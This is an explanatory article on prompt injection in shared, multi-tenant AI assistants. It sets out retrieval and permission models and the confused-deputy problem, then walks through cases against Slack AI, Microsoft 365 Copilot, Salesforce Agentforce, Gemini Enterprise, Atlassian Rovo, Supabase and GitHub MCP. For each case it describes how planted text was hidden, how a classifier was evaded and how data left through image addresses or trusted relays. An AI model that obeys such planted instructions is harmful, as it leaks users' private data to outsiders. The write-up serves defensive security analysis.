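# Prompt injection across tenant and permission boundaries in shared AI systems

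## How shared AI assistants work and which boundaries they must keep

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It matters most where one AI assistant serves many people who are not allowed to see each other's data. Software companies now build such assistants into products for email, customer support, document storage and databases, and a single product holds the records of many organisations. Each organisation is a tenant, a customer whose data the software must keep separate from other customers' data. Access also differs within a tenant, since a payroll clerk and a receptionist at the same company may be allowed to read different things. An attacker who gets the assistant to read their text can sometimes make it move data across these boundaries or change data on the other side.

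For example, a helpdesk product might have two customers, North and South. Each company has ordinary staff and a payroll team. Anyone, inside or outside the company, can email its helpdesk, and the product turns the email into a ticket. Ordinary staff at North can open North's general tickets, but only North's payroll team can open its tickets about salaries and bank details. Nobody at North should see any of South's data. The vendor has added an assistant that answers questions about tickets, edits records and sends replies.

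### From sign-in to answer

Suppose a payroll clerk at North asks which salary complaints are still open. When the clerk signed in, an identity provider (a service that checks who people are) issued a token, a small record of identity that is sent with each request. In Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution*, the application passes the question and the token to an orchestrator, the ordinary program that runs the steps around the model. Amazon Web Services' *Multi-tenant RAG implementation with Amazon Bedrock and Amazon OpenSearch Service for SaaS* describes much the same arrangement for call-centre software, where the token carries a tenant ID that the search engine uses to determine which records the request may access.

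The model learned nothing about North's tickets in training, so the orchestrator has to find the relevant ones and put them in front of it. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search typically turns the question into a list of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are similar, and similarity has nothing to do with permission. A ticket from South about late salaries might match the clerk's question better than anything of North's. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write down what safe retrieval has to return, for a question q from a user u:

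{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here D is the whole collection of documents, θ is the relevance cut-off, and P is the access policy. Search methods apply only the relevance condition. When Arceo and Narsing ran searches without the permission condition, 98 to 100% of their probes returned another tenant's data without any attack.

Vendors suggest different ways to keep tenants' data separate. AWS lists three: a separate search system for each tenant, a separate index for each tenant inside a shared system, or one shared index in which every document carries a tenant ID and a filter applies to every search. Sharing an index tends to cost less, but then only the filter keeps one tenant from seeing another's documents. Microsoft recommends routing all queries through a single component, so that no other code can query the data stores directly.

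The orchestrator then assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives at once: the vendor's standing instructions, the clerk's question, earlier turns of the conversation and the tickets that the search returned. The model generates its answer from this text.

Many assistants can also act by calling tools, which are functions that do things like query a database, make a web request or send an email. The context window of these assistants includes descriptions of the tools. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model emits a structured call, the host program executes it, and the result can shape what the model does next. This cycle can repeat many times before the clerk sees a reply. A common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets assistants connect to outside tools and data. The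 same paper cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

The model never opens a database itself. Another program does, and much depends on whose credential that program uses. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which settles whether the caller may perform a particular action. A ticket database can verify that a request came from North's assistant and still have no information about whether the assistant is working for a payroll clerk or a receptionist. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that many organisations share as a service, avoids this problem by working within the signed-in user's permissions. Microsoft says that Copilot has no tenant-wide view and cannot reach data that the user could not open.

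### Why instructions and data run together

Up to the context window, all of this is conventional software with conventional access control. Inside the window, the vendor's rules, the clerk's question and a stranger's email become one run of text. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write an assistant's next action as a sample from the model:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

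Here f is the model, p is the user's request, Tr is the record of earlier actions and their results, and M is memory, which includes the vendor's instructions. The stranger's email enters through Tr. The function takes p, Tr and M as inputs, and nothing in it ensures that the model follows p and uses Tr only as information.

Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when a longer prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks. Willison chose the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the input contains a command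 of its own. Developers were building products on GPT-3 in a similar way, by joining their instructions to whatever the user had typed.

Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never executes the input. In an initial post, Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but one GPT-3 variant already took instructions and input as separate fields, and attacks through the input field still worked. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison admitted to having no reliable answer. In April 2023, Willison added to the initial post that separate fields looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current model architectures.

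David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that parameterised queries work because a database engine processes commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from the text so far. Developers can mark untrusted text or train the model to prioritise its instructions, but David C regards these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. His argument is about whether prevention can be guaranteed, and experiments are still needed to measure how often attacks succeed against a well-trained model.

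Goodside's examples were direct injection, where the attacker types to the assistant. At North, that would be an employee trying to talk the assistant out of the vendor's rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection, where the attacker plants text in content that the assistant will read later. They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own. The planted text could be on a web page but invisible to human readers, arrive by email or be hidden in an image. It could also be a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process untrusted documents to letting a computer run arbitrary code. For a shared product, the important change is that an attacker no longer needs access to the assistant, so anyone who can email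 North's helpdesk can try indirect injection.

Some instructions in documents are legitimate. If the clerk asks the assistant to do what the head of payroll requested in a ticket, the assistant should follow the ticket. Siu and colleagues therefore include authority in their definitions. Indirect injection occurs when the assistant follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. Direct injection occurs when an authorised user's input conflicts with the task set by higher-ranking instructions, such as the vendor's. Because the same sentence can be an attack in one ticket and a legitimate request in another, a filter that checks only the wording will get some cases wrong.

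### Boundaries between tenants and inside them

The tenant boundary separates North from South. Microsoft notes that a product usually needs finer rules than that. In its healthcare example, patients see only their own records, clinicians see their patients' records, finance staff see financial data, and an auditor sees data for every patient. The helpdesk has a finer boundary of this kind around payroll, and a chat product would also have them around private channels.

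The tenant boundary is easier to keep than the permission boundaries inside a company. A user normally belongs to one company and seldom moves to another, and a vendor can put each company's data in a separate store. Permission boundaries inside a company overlap, and they change whenever someone switches teams or shares a folder.

Most published cases of prompt injection concern boundaries inside one tenant, though nobody seems to have counted them systematically. The reports on Rovo, the assistant built into Atlassian's workplace software, are typical. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click attack, which requires nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. Planted text made Rovo send internal tickets and documents to an attacker. The Hacker News (2026) also reported a one-click attack that extracted a private API key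 (a password for programs). The attacks put at risk any data the signed-in victim could reach, but the demonstrations did not break the separation between Atlassian's customers.

There are exceptions. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* (2026) describes how an attacker in one tenant could use an assistant in a shared workspace to obtain private data from another. Google received the report in December 2025 and added a warning for users in March 2026. Even here, the assistant fetched the data with the victim's own access, and the data crossed between the tenants because they were sharing something. Many products deliberately allow sharing between tenants. Microsoft points out that Copilot respects the permissions an organisation grants to outsiders, for instance through shared channels in Teams.

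### The confused deputy

Security engineers have called one version of this problem the "confused deputy" since 1988. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

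Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. Barring the compiler from writing debugging output to the system directory would have blocked users who had legitimate business there, and barring it from the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The underlying fault was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and could not indicate which it was using for a given action. Such a program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its wide authority tricks it into using that authority for them. Hardy's remedy was to have the user hand over a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it, so that the compiler could never use its own authority on a user's file by accident.

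An AI assistant is a risky deputy because text it reads can redirect it. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content from a tool gains the user's authority. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable", arguing that engineers can repair a compiler like Hardy's but can only reduce the risk from a model.

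### Three crossings at the helpdesk

An outsider with no account at North or South emails North's helpdesk and hides instructions for the assistant in text too faint for a person to notice. Later, a payroll clerk asks the assistant to summarize the week's tickets. The assistant retrieves the email along with several salary tickets, follows the hidden instructions, and puts a salary figure into the address of an image. When the clerk's browser loads the image, it sends the figure to the outsider's server. The image is an exfiltration channel, a route by which data reaches the attacker. Links, web requests and outgoing emails can also serve as channels. Every permission check worked correctly, because the clerk was allowed to read everything the assistant retrieved. But the assistant then sent the figure to someone who wasn't allowed to see it. This violated what Siu and colleagues call data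 isolation, the requirement that flows of information respect permission boundaries. The attacks on Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) also sent data that a user was allowed to read to someone who was not.

Suppose the vendor took a shortcut and gave the assistant's search tool a single account that can read every ticket at North. An ordinary employee asks what a colleague earns. The search tool checks the assistant's credential, which covers payroll tickets, and returns the answer. Arceo and Narsing list this use of the assistant's credentials, in place of the user's permissions, among the standard weaknesses of such systems. The vendor may have told the model not to discuss salaries, but that instruction in the context window is then the only protection for payroll, and direct injection can override it. If the account can also read South's tickets, the employee can cross the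 tenant boundary the same way.

Text that one user writes can also act in another user's session without any data leaving the company. Suppose an employee at North edits a shared help article about changing bank details and adds a line meant for the assistant. Weeks later, a payroll clerk asks the assistant to update someone's bank account. The assistant reads the article and enters the employee's account number. The employee was allowed to edit the article and the clerk was allowed to change the account, but nobody had allowed the employee to direct a payroll change. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injection could copy itself into an assistant's memory and return in later sessions, or spread from user to user through email like a computer worm. Real attacks can combine these crossings, as in the BigQuery case, where the attacker's instructions ran in the victim's session and the victim's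 data then went to the attacker.

Researchers and vendors disagree about where to stop these attacks. Some think developers should train the model to recognise and refuse instructions from people without authority. Others assume the model may leak anything it sees, so they want the permission system to check each user's rights before the model can reach any data or tool. A third group would control the flow of data by labelling each piece with its origin and permitted readers and blocking any action the labels forbid. A fourth would design the product to give the assistant so little power to read, send or change things that a successful injection could do little harm.

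## Attacks that send a user's own data to an outsider

In the first of the helpdesk attacks, an email from a stranger made North's assistant send out a salary figure. Since 2024, security companies have demonstrated attacks like this on assistants from Slack, Microsoft, Salesforce, Google and Atlassian. In nearly all of them, an attacker plants text where the assistant will find it, and a user later asks an ordinary question. The assistant's search returns the planted text together with private data. The model follows the planted instructions, and the data leaves through a link, an image or a web request.

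### How permitted reads become a leak

The stranger's email meets both conditions in Arceo and Narsing's rule for safe retrieval, because the clerk is allowed to read it and the stranger can write it to match questions that clerks are likely to ask. The rule doesn't cover who will receive the answer, so permission checks let these attacks through.

The access log, which typically records which account opened which record and when, would also look normal. It would show a payroll clerk's account opening payroll tickets, as it does every working day. To find the attack, an investigator would have to read the planted email or the model's reply, or notice the outgoing request.

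The salary figure was sent out in the address of an image, and the address of a link or a web request can carry data in the same way. Chat windows usually turn Markdown (a plain-text notation for formatting) into working links and images, which helps the attacker. The user has to click a link, but the browser fetches an image as soon as the reply appears.

Vendors have tried to block this route. One common defence is a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load images and other material. Three of the attacks below got past such a policy because it included a site that the attacker could buy or use as a relay.

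### A public channel in Slack

Slack is a workplace chat service that belongs to Salesforce. A company's Slack workspace has public channels, which every member can search and read, and private channels, which are open only to their own members. Slack AI answers questions about the messages in both. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how to steal an API key from a private channel with its help. (PromptArmor is a company that monitors the AI features in its clients' software.)

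The victim had saved the key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel and posted a message there. Nobody else joined that channel, and others would find it only by searching for it. But Slack AI searched every public channel, including those the user had never joined. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both the victim's note and the attacker's message.

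The attacker's message mentioned the key by name, which made the message look relevant. It also contained instructions to answer with an error message and a link for logging in again, with the key inside the link's address. The attacker didn't know the key, so the message contained a placeholder for the model to replace. Slack AI showed the fake error, and when the victim clicked the link, the key appeared in the attacker's server log.

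Slack AI read the secret in the private channel and the attacker's instructions in the public one. The attacker did not need to join the private channel or ask Slack AI a question, because Slack AI read that channel in the victim's session with the victim's permission.

The victim would have had trouble working out what happened. Slack AI was meant to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but here it cited only the victim's own note. The attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, PromptArmor planted text that made Slack AI show a phishing link (a link to a fake login page) when a user asked about their manager's messages. That time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel, so its citations seem to have depended partly on chance.

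PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August and sent more videos and screenshots the next day. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in the first video came from a public channel, which any member can search without joining, and called this "intended behavior." Slack was right about how public channels work, but the complaint was about a secret leaking from a private one. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem.

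PromptArmor published its account on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described a scenario in which someone with an existing account in the workspace could phish other users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, Slack did not directly confirm that the patched issue was the one PromptArmor had found, though the dates match.

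Slack correctly said that the attacker needed an account and the victim had to click a link. But at a company with thousands of employees, thousands of people have an account. Employees also have more reason to trust a link from their company's own assistant than one in a strange email.

The first condition may not have held for long. On 14 August, the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files as well as messages. PromptArmor predicted that an outsider could then hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it, but it had finished testing before the change and had not tried this. A Slack spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* said the patch stops attackers from exploiting the issue, but Slack did not explain what the patch changed. SC Media asked Salesforce specifically about files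 and got no answer.

### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found and disclosed in June 2025. Copilot searches a user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how a single email could make Copilot send private data to the sender. The attack required no click from the user and no involvement from a colleague.

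First, Copilot's search had to return the email. A short email on one topic would match only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with separate sections on everyday office subjects such as onboarding and leave. Search systems often split long documents and index each piece separately, which gives one email many chances to match. In the demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

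The email also had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injection. The researchers wrote the instructions as if for the employee who received the email, and never mentioned an AI. This is hard for any filter to detect, because real business emails often contain instructions to their recipients.

The researchers then needed a way to get the data out. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed some less common ways of writing a link in Markdown, so an attack could work if the employee clicked. The filter missed images written in these ways too, and those load without a click. The content security policy still stopthe browser from contacting an unknown server, so the researchers went through the list of permitted sites. They found a SharePoint service that would forward a request, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to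 the attacker's site. Then they found a Teams service that would fetch an outside address without an invitation. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, as the policy allowed, and that server passed the data to the attacker.

The email also contained an instruction not to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer.

The term "zero-click" can be misleading here, because the employee did have to ask Copilot about something the email covered. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes a victim who at least occasionally asks Copilot things like "summarize my recent emails", which is a modest assumption. The attack could expose anything in the context window: the conversation so far, the files and messages that Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

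#### Severity, fix and exploitation

The flaw is listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) gives two severity scores on the ten-point CVSS scale, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high and agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account or any action by the victim.

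Most of the gap comes from the "scope" item, which records whether a flaw in one component does damage in another under a different security authority. Microsoft marked the scope as changed, while the database listed it as unchanged. Microsoft also counted a small effect on data integrity, and the database listed none. The disagreement over scope is another case of the confused deputy question, which is whether an assistant that leaks a user's files has crossed a security boundary or only misused access it already had.

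Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began partial fixes in the spring and completed the repair on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory followed on 11 June. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. In the GCVE entry, an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none".

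Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. It worked on a live commercial product, but only the researchers who found it are known to have used it. Copilot was running on GPT-4 at the time, so we can't infer from this case how often a current model would follow the instructions in the same email.

#### A name for the underlying fault

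Ravia argues that "prompt injection" is too broad a term to build defences around, and proposes the narrower term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it. The email has the same role as the customer in Hardy's compiler example.

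On this view, the warning sign in the EchoLeak email was its reference to information outside itself. A request for the most sensitive item in the conversation is suspicious in a stranger's message, even if it is phrased politely. Reddy and Gujral make a related proposal to keep outside content strictly separate from internal documents in the context window.

People often want an assistant to use external content and internal data together. If a customer emails to ask when an order will ship, a useful assistant reads the email, looks up the order and drafts a reply, using internal data to respond to an outsider's message. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that separating the two might cause Copilot to ignore relevant information.

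### A web form and a shared document

Later in 2025, the security company Noma found similar flaws in products from Salesforce and Google. To exploit the Salesforce flaw, ForcedLeak, an attacker didn't even need an employee's email address. Many companies that use Salesforce have a form on their public website, called Web-to-Lead, that saves a visitor's entries as a sales lead in the company's customer database. As The Hacker News (2025) reports, Noma put instructions in the form's description field and waited for an employee to process the lead with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Agentforce carried out both the employee's request and the hidden instructions. It looked up sensitive information about leads and sent it out in a request for an image.

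Salesforce had a list of trusted domains for such requests, but nobody had kept it up to date, and one domain on it had expired. Anyone could buy that domain for about $5. Noma called the result "a trusted exfiltration channel", according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. The flaw's CVSS score was 9.4, slightly above Microsoft's score for EchoLeak, but Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, notes that the flaw affected only organisations that had enabled Web-to-Lead.

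Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025. By late September Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun to block its agents from sending output to URLs outside a trusted list. Salesforce described this as a control on data leaving "after a successful prompt injection", and did not promise that Agentforce would stop following instructions in web forms.

The Google flaw, GeminiJack, affected Gemini Enterprise, which answers employees' questions from a company's email, calendars and documents, and a related product called Vertex AI Search. An attacker could plant instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* gives Noma's example of a shared document about budgets. When an employee later asks to see the company's budgets, Gemini retrieves the document, follows its instructions, and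 searches for material containing words like "confidential" or "salary". The results go to the attacker in the address of an image, and the employee still gets the budget figures.

The extra search made GeminiJack more dangerous than an attack that can only take what the user's question has already retrieved. An employee's question about budgets could lead to the theft of legal documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, each organisation chooses in advance which sources Gemini can search, and Gemini then has access to them for every question. That choice limits what one planted document can reach.

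SecurityWeek dates Noma's report to May 2025, while Infosecurity Magazine dates it to June. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their retrieval systems, and separated the two products so that they no longer share language-model workflows.

It is unclear how much Google fixed. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* quotes Noma's blog post as saying that the fix addresses the "core issue" of confusion between instructions and content. But Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know what Google had changed. David C thinks solving this confusion may never be possible, so it seems more likely that the fix closed only this particular attack path.

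### Two cases from 2026

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published a year after EchoLeak, describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. This time the attacker planted the text in a link. Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a question as part of its web address, so a link can open the page with a search already filled in. Copilot treated any text in that part of the address as a request and carried it out as soon as the page opened. When the victim clicked the link, which led to a genuine Microsoft site, Copilot searched the victim's email and put the title of a message into the address of an image. Varonis used the example of a login code, which email titles sometimes contain.

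Microsoft defended against images in Copilot's answers by converting each finished answer into plain text. But Copilot displays an answer while still generating it, so the browser loaded the image before the conversion. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has a feature that fetches an image from any address to analyse it. Bing's server therefore passed the stolen title to the attacker.

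Ravia had published Copilot's list of permitted image sites in the EchoLeak report, and bing.com was on it. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but a year later a different attacker used Bing, another service on the list, for the same purpose. Varonis recommends that security teams check their lists for any site that will fetch an address supplied by a user.

SearchLeak also differs from the other attacks in that the planted text enters the context window as the user's own question. In the Slack, EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack attacks, it arrives among the retrieved documents, so a model that never followed instructions in documents would be safe. Such a model would still carry out the attacker's request in SearchLeak, because nothing in the text shows that the user didn't write it. To stop this, the search page would have to treat a question from a link differently from one that the user typed,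 for instance by waiting for the user to confirm it.

The attacker could reach the victim's email, calendar, and files on SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft has patched the flaw (CVE-2026-42824). The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled it critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. For a flaw that exposes confidential data over a network and does no other harm, the CVSS formula gives 6.5 if the victim has to act and 7.5 if not. Microsoft and the database may have disagreed about whether one click on a Microsoft link counts as the victim acting.

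The August 2026 attack on Atlassian's Rovo sent data out through Rovo's own tool for fetching web pages, rather than through the browser. Rovo works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks and tickets, and Confluence, which holds documents. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploaded a guide containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to an address on the attacker's site, and opened that address without asking for approval. The tool had no protection against addresses that the model had generated during the task.

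The attack still worked with web search turned off. Atlassian offers a setting that turns it off for a whole organisation, but Rovo has separate tools for searching the web and opening the results, and the setting removed only the search tool. This is worse than having no setting, because an administrator who had used it had good reason to think that Rovo could no longer contact outside sites.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, although the user in the demonstration uploaded the file. The label makes sense if uploading a file counts as ordinary use. PromptArmor says the injected text could also arrive in a support ticket or through a connected outside service. A user who returned to the chat later would see sensible suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the theft. Rovo also displayed images from the model's output, which gave attackers a second possible way to send data out.

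Rovo is the only one of these products with no reported fix. PromptArmor reported the vulnerability to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the researchers, but PromptArmor says the company sent nothing more despite over two months of follow-ups. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who could plant the text | What the victim did | Exfiltration channel | Fix |
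|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | Anyone with an account in the workspace | Asked for a key, then clicked a link | Link with the key in its address | Slack released a patch on 20 August 2024 without details |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Anyone who could email the victim | Asked Copilot about a topic the email covered | Image request relayed by a Teams service | Microsoft repaired its servers in May 2025 |
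| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Anyone who could fill in the company's web form | Asked Agentforce to process a sales lead | Image request to an expired domain on the trusted list | Salesforce recovered the domain and restricted outgoing addresses |
| GeminiJack, December 2025 | Anyone who could email, invite or share a document with an employee | Searched for a related topic | Image request to the attacker's server | Google changed its retrieval systems by November 2025 |
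| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Anyone who could send the victim a link | Clicked the link | Image request relayed by Bing | Microsoft released a patch |
| Rovo, August 2026 | Anyone who could get a file or ticket in front of Rovo | Uploaded a file and asked for help with tickets | Rovo's own page-fetching tool | None when PromptArmor published |

Only the Slack AI attack required an account inside the organisation. In the other cases, a stranger could start the attack by sending something companies can't easily refuse, such as an email or a sales enquiry. None of the attackers had to break into anything or learn a password.

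Where vendors have given details, much of the repair work went into blocking the routes by which data could leave. Salesforce restricted the addresses to which data could be sent, and Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began to remove the problematic kinds of links and images from incoming content. These fixes are quick and stop the published attack, but the two Copilot cases show that a large product has many such routes and that researchers keep finding new ones. Whether a vendor can close all of them depends on how much it decides the assistant should be able to do.

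All six accounts come from companies that sell security products, which have a reason to exaggerate flaws. However, Slack, Microsoft, Salesforce and Google all changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. The Rovo account has less support because Atlassian has only acknowledged receiving the report.

There is no public evidence that criminals stole anything with EchoLeak or the Slack AI attack. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone who could detect the attacks looked for them. A customer who checked its own access logs would have seen employees reading their own files. Microsoft, however, could in principle look for requests to strange addresses in its Teams service, which the EchoLeak data passed through. The Rovo attack sends its request from Atlassian's own tool, so Atlassian is probably the only party that could say whether anyone has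 used the attack.

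## Attacks that use authority the requester lacks

EchoLeak and the similar attacks could take only what the victim could read. But an assistant can also have more authority than the person using it. For example, the helpdesk search tool used a single account that could read every ticket at North.

### The formal condition

Siu and colleagues define this attack with a permission graph. Users, programs, files and databases are the points of the graph, and a set R contains the pair (a, b) whenever a has permission to access or influence b. The agent has its own pairs in R, separate from those of its users. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent, acting on a signed-in user's request, accesses a target for which

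(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

At North, the user could be a receptionist, the agent could be the search tool with its broad account, and the target could be the payroll tickets. If the account also has access to South's tickets, the condition holds for those too.

A request can use authority the requester lacks without any trickery. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks to see all employee salaries. A receptionist might ask this without knowing that the figures are off limits. The remedy is fairly simple in principle. If the search tool runs the receptionist's queries with the receptionist's own permissions, no wording can make it return the payroll tickets.

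However, the condition is about the signed-in user, and in the best-documented cases that user had every right to the data. The person without the right was someone else, who had written a support ticket or a bug report that the agent read. Siu and colleagues would class these cases as indirect injection. They are still confused deputies in Hardy's sense, and the condition covers them if we replace the user with the author of the instruction that the agent followed:

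(author, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

This version is much harder to enforce. A program can identify the user from the sign-in token, but to identify who wrote the instruction, it has to trace the model's action to the piece of text that caused it. Siu and colleagues call this "instruction attribution" and treat it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

EchoLeak also fits the second version, because the stranger who sent the email had no right to the victim's files. The cases below differ mainly in how much access the agent's credential gave beyond what the task needed.

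### Where the extra authority comes from

People usually choose the broad credential for convenience. The simplest way to connect an assistant to a database is through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and has a fixed key. Surapani and colleagues point out that anyone who has such a key can use it, so the database can't distinguish a normal request from one caused by an injection.

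Tokens that users grant to programs can be narrower, but often not by much. A permission called "email.send" doesn't specify the recipients, and "files.read" doesn't specify which files the task needs. One token may cover all of a user's projects. Developers also tend to grant permissions in advance, because nobody knows which tools an agent will need until it starts work. Surapani and colleagues would prefer to issue each permission when an action requires it, but they concede that no widely adopted method can express a task's purpose in a form that a server can enforce. A clerk who asks the assistant to "triage these tickets" has stated a goal and left the model to work out the steps.

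An agent's authority can also grow after the initial approval. If a company approves an agent to read calendars, a new tool might later give it access to email or payments, with no change to the agent's own code.

When one agent summarises a task and passes it to another, the second may call a tool with a credential that identifies the program but not the user. The tool then receives a valid request with no record of what the user originally wanted. An agent may also inherit permissions it doesn't need, such as permission to edit a document it only has to summarise.

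### A support ticket and a database key

Supabase provides databases to software developers. Its databases support row-level security, a set of rules that control which rows each account can see, so that a customer can read only their own support tickets. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company General Analysis in which these rules gave no protection. A developer had connected the coding assistant Cursor to a Supabase database through MCP, and Cursor used a key called "service_role", which is exempt from row-level security.

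The attacker was a customer who submitted a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant. When the developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, it read the instructions, opened a table of integration tokens (credentials for connecting to other services), and wrote the contents into the ticket, where the customer could read them. The attack needed no image or outside server because the data reached the attacker through the database.

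The attack used the authority of the developer, who could legitimately read the whole database. But listing support tickets doesn't require access to a table of credentials or permission to write anything.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls the problem a property of how language models interact with tools, not a vulnerability specific to MCP. Supabase also says that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which the database still enforces, though it acknowledges that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The database applied its rules correctly, but those rules exempted the account the assistant was using. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

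Supabase had already tried to make the model resist injected commands by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow them, and had tested this on weaker models that are easier to fool. It also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It reports that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped Cursor from writing to the ticket, but it still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode. An agent with read access can still expose data in other ways, such as through another tool.

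Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers. This would prevent the attack but also rule out the developer's request, because the latest support tickets are production data. Supabase observes that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database and no security team. These customers are most at risk and also the least likely to follow the advice.

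### A public issue and private repositories

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an issue on a public repository led an agent to access the same owner's private repositories.

The researchers created a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories with personal information. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the owner's account through GitHub's MCP server. Then they filed an issue asking for more information about the project's author. When the owner asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. Anyone could read the name of a private project, the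 owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped this attack. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Supabase also warns of approval fatigue, and adds that the important part of a request may be off screen.

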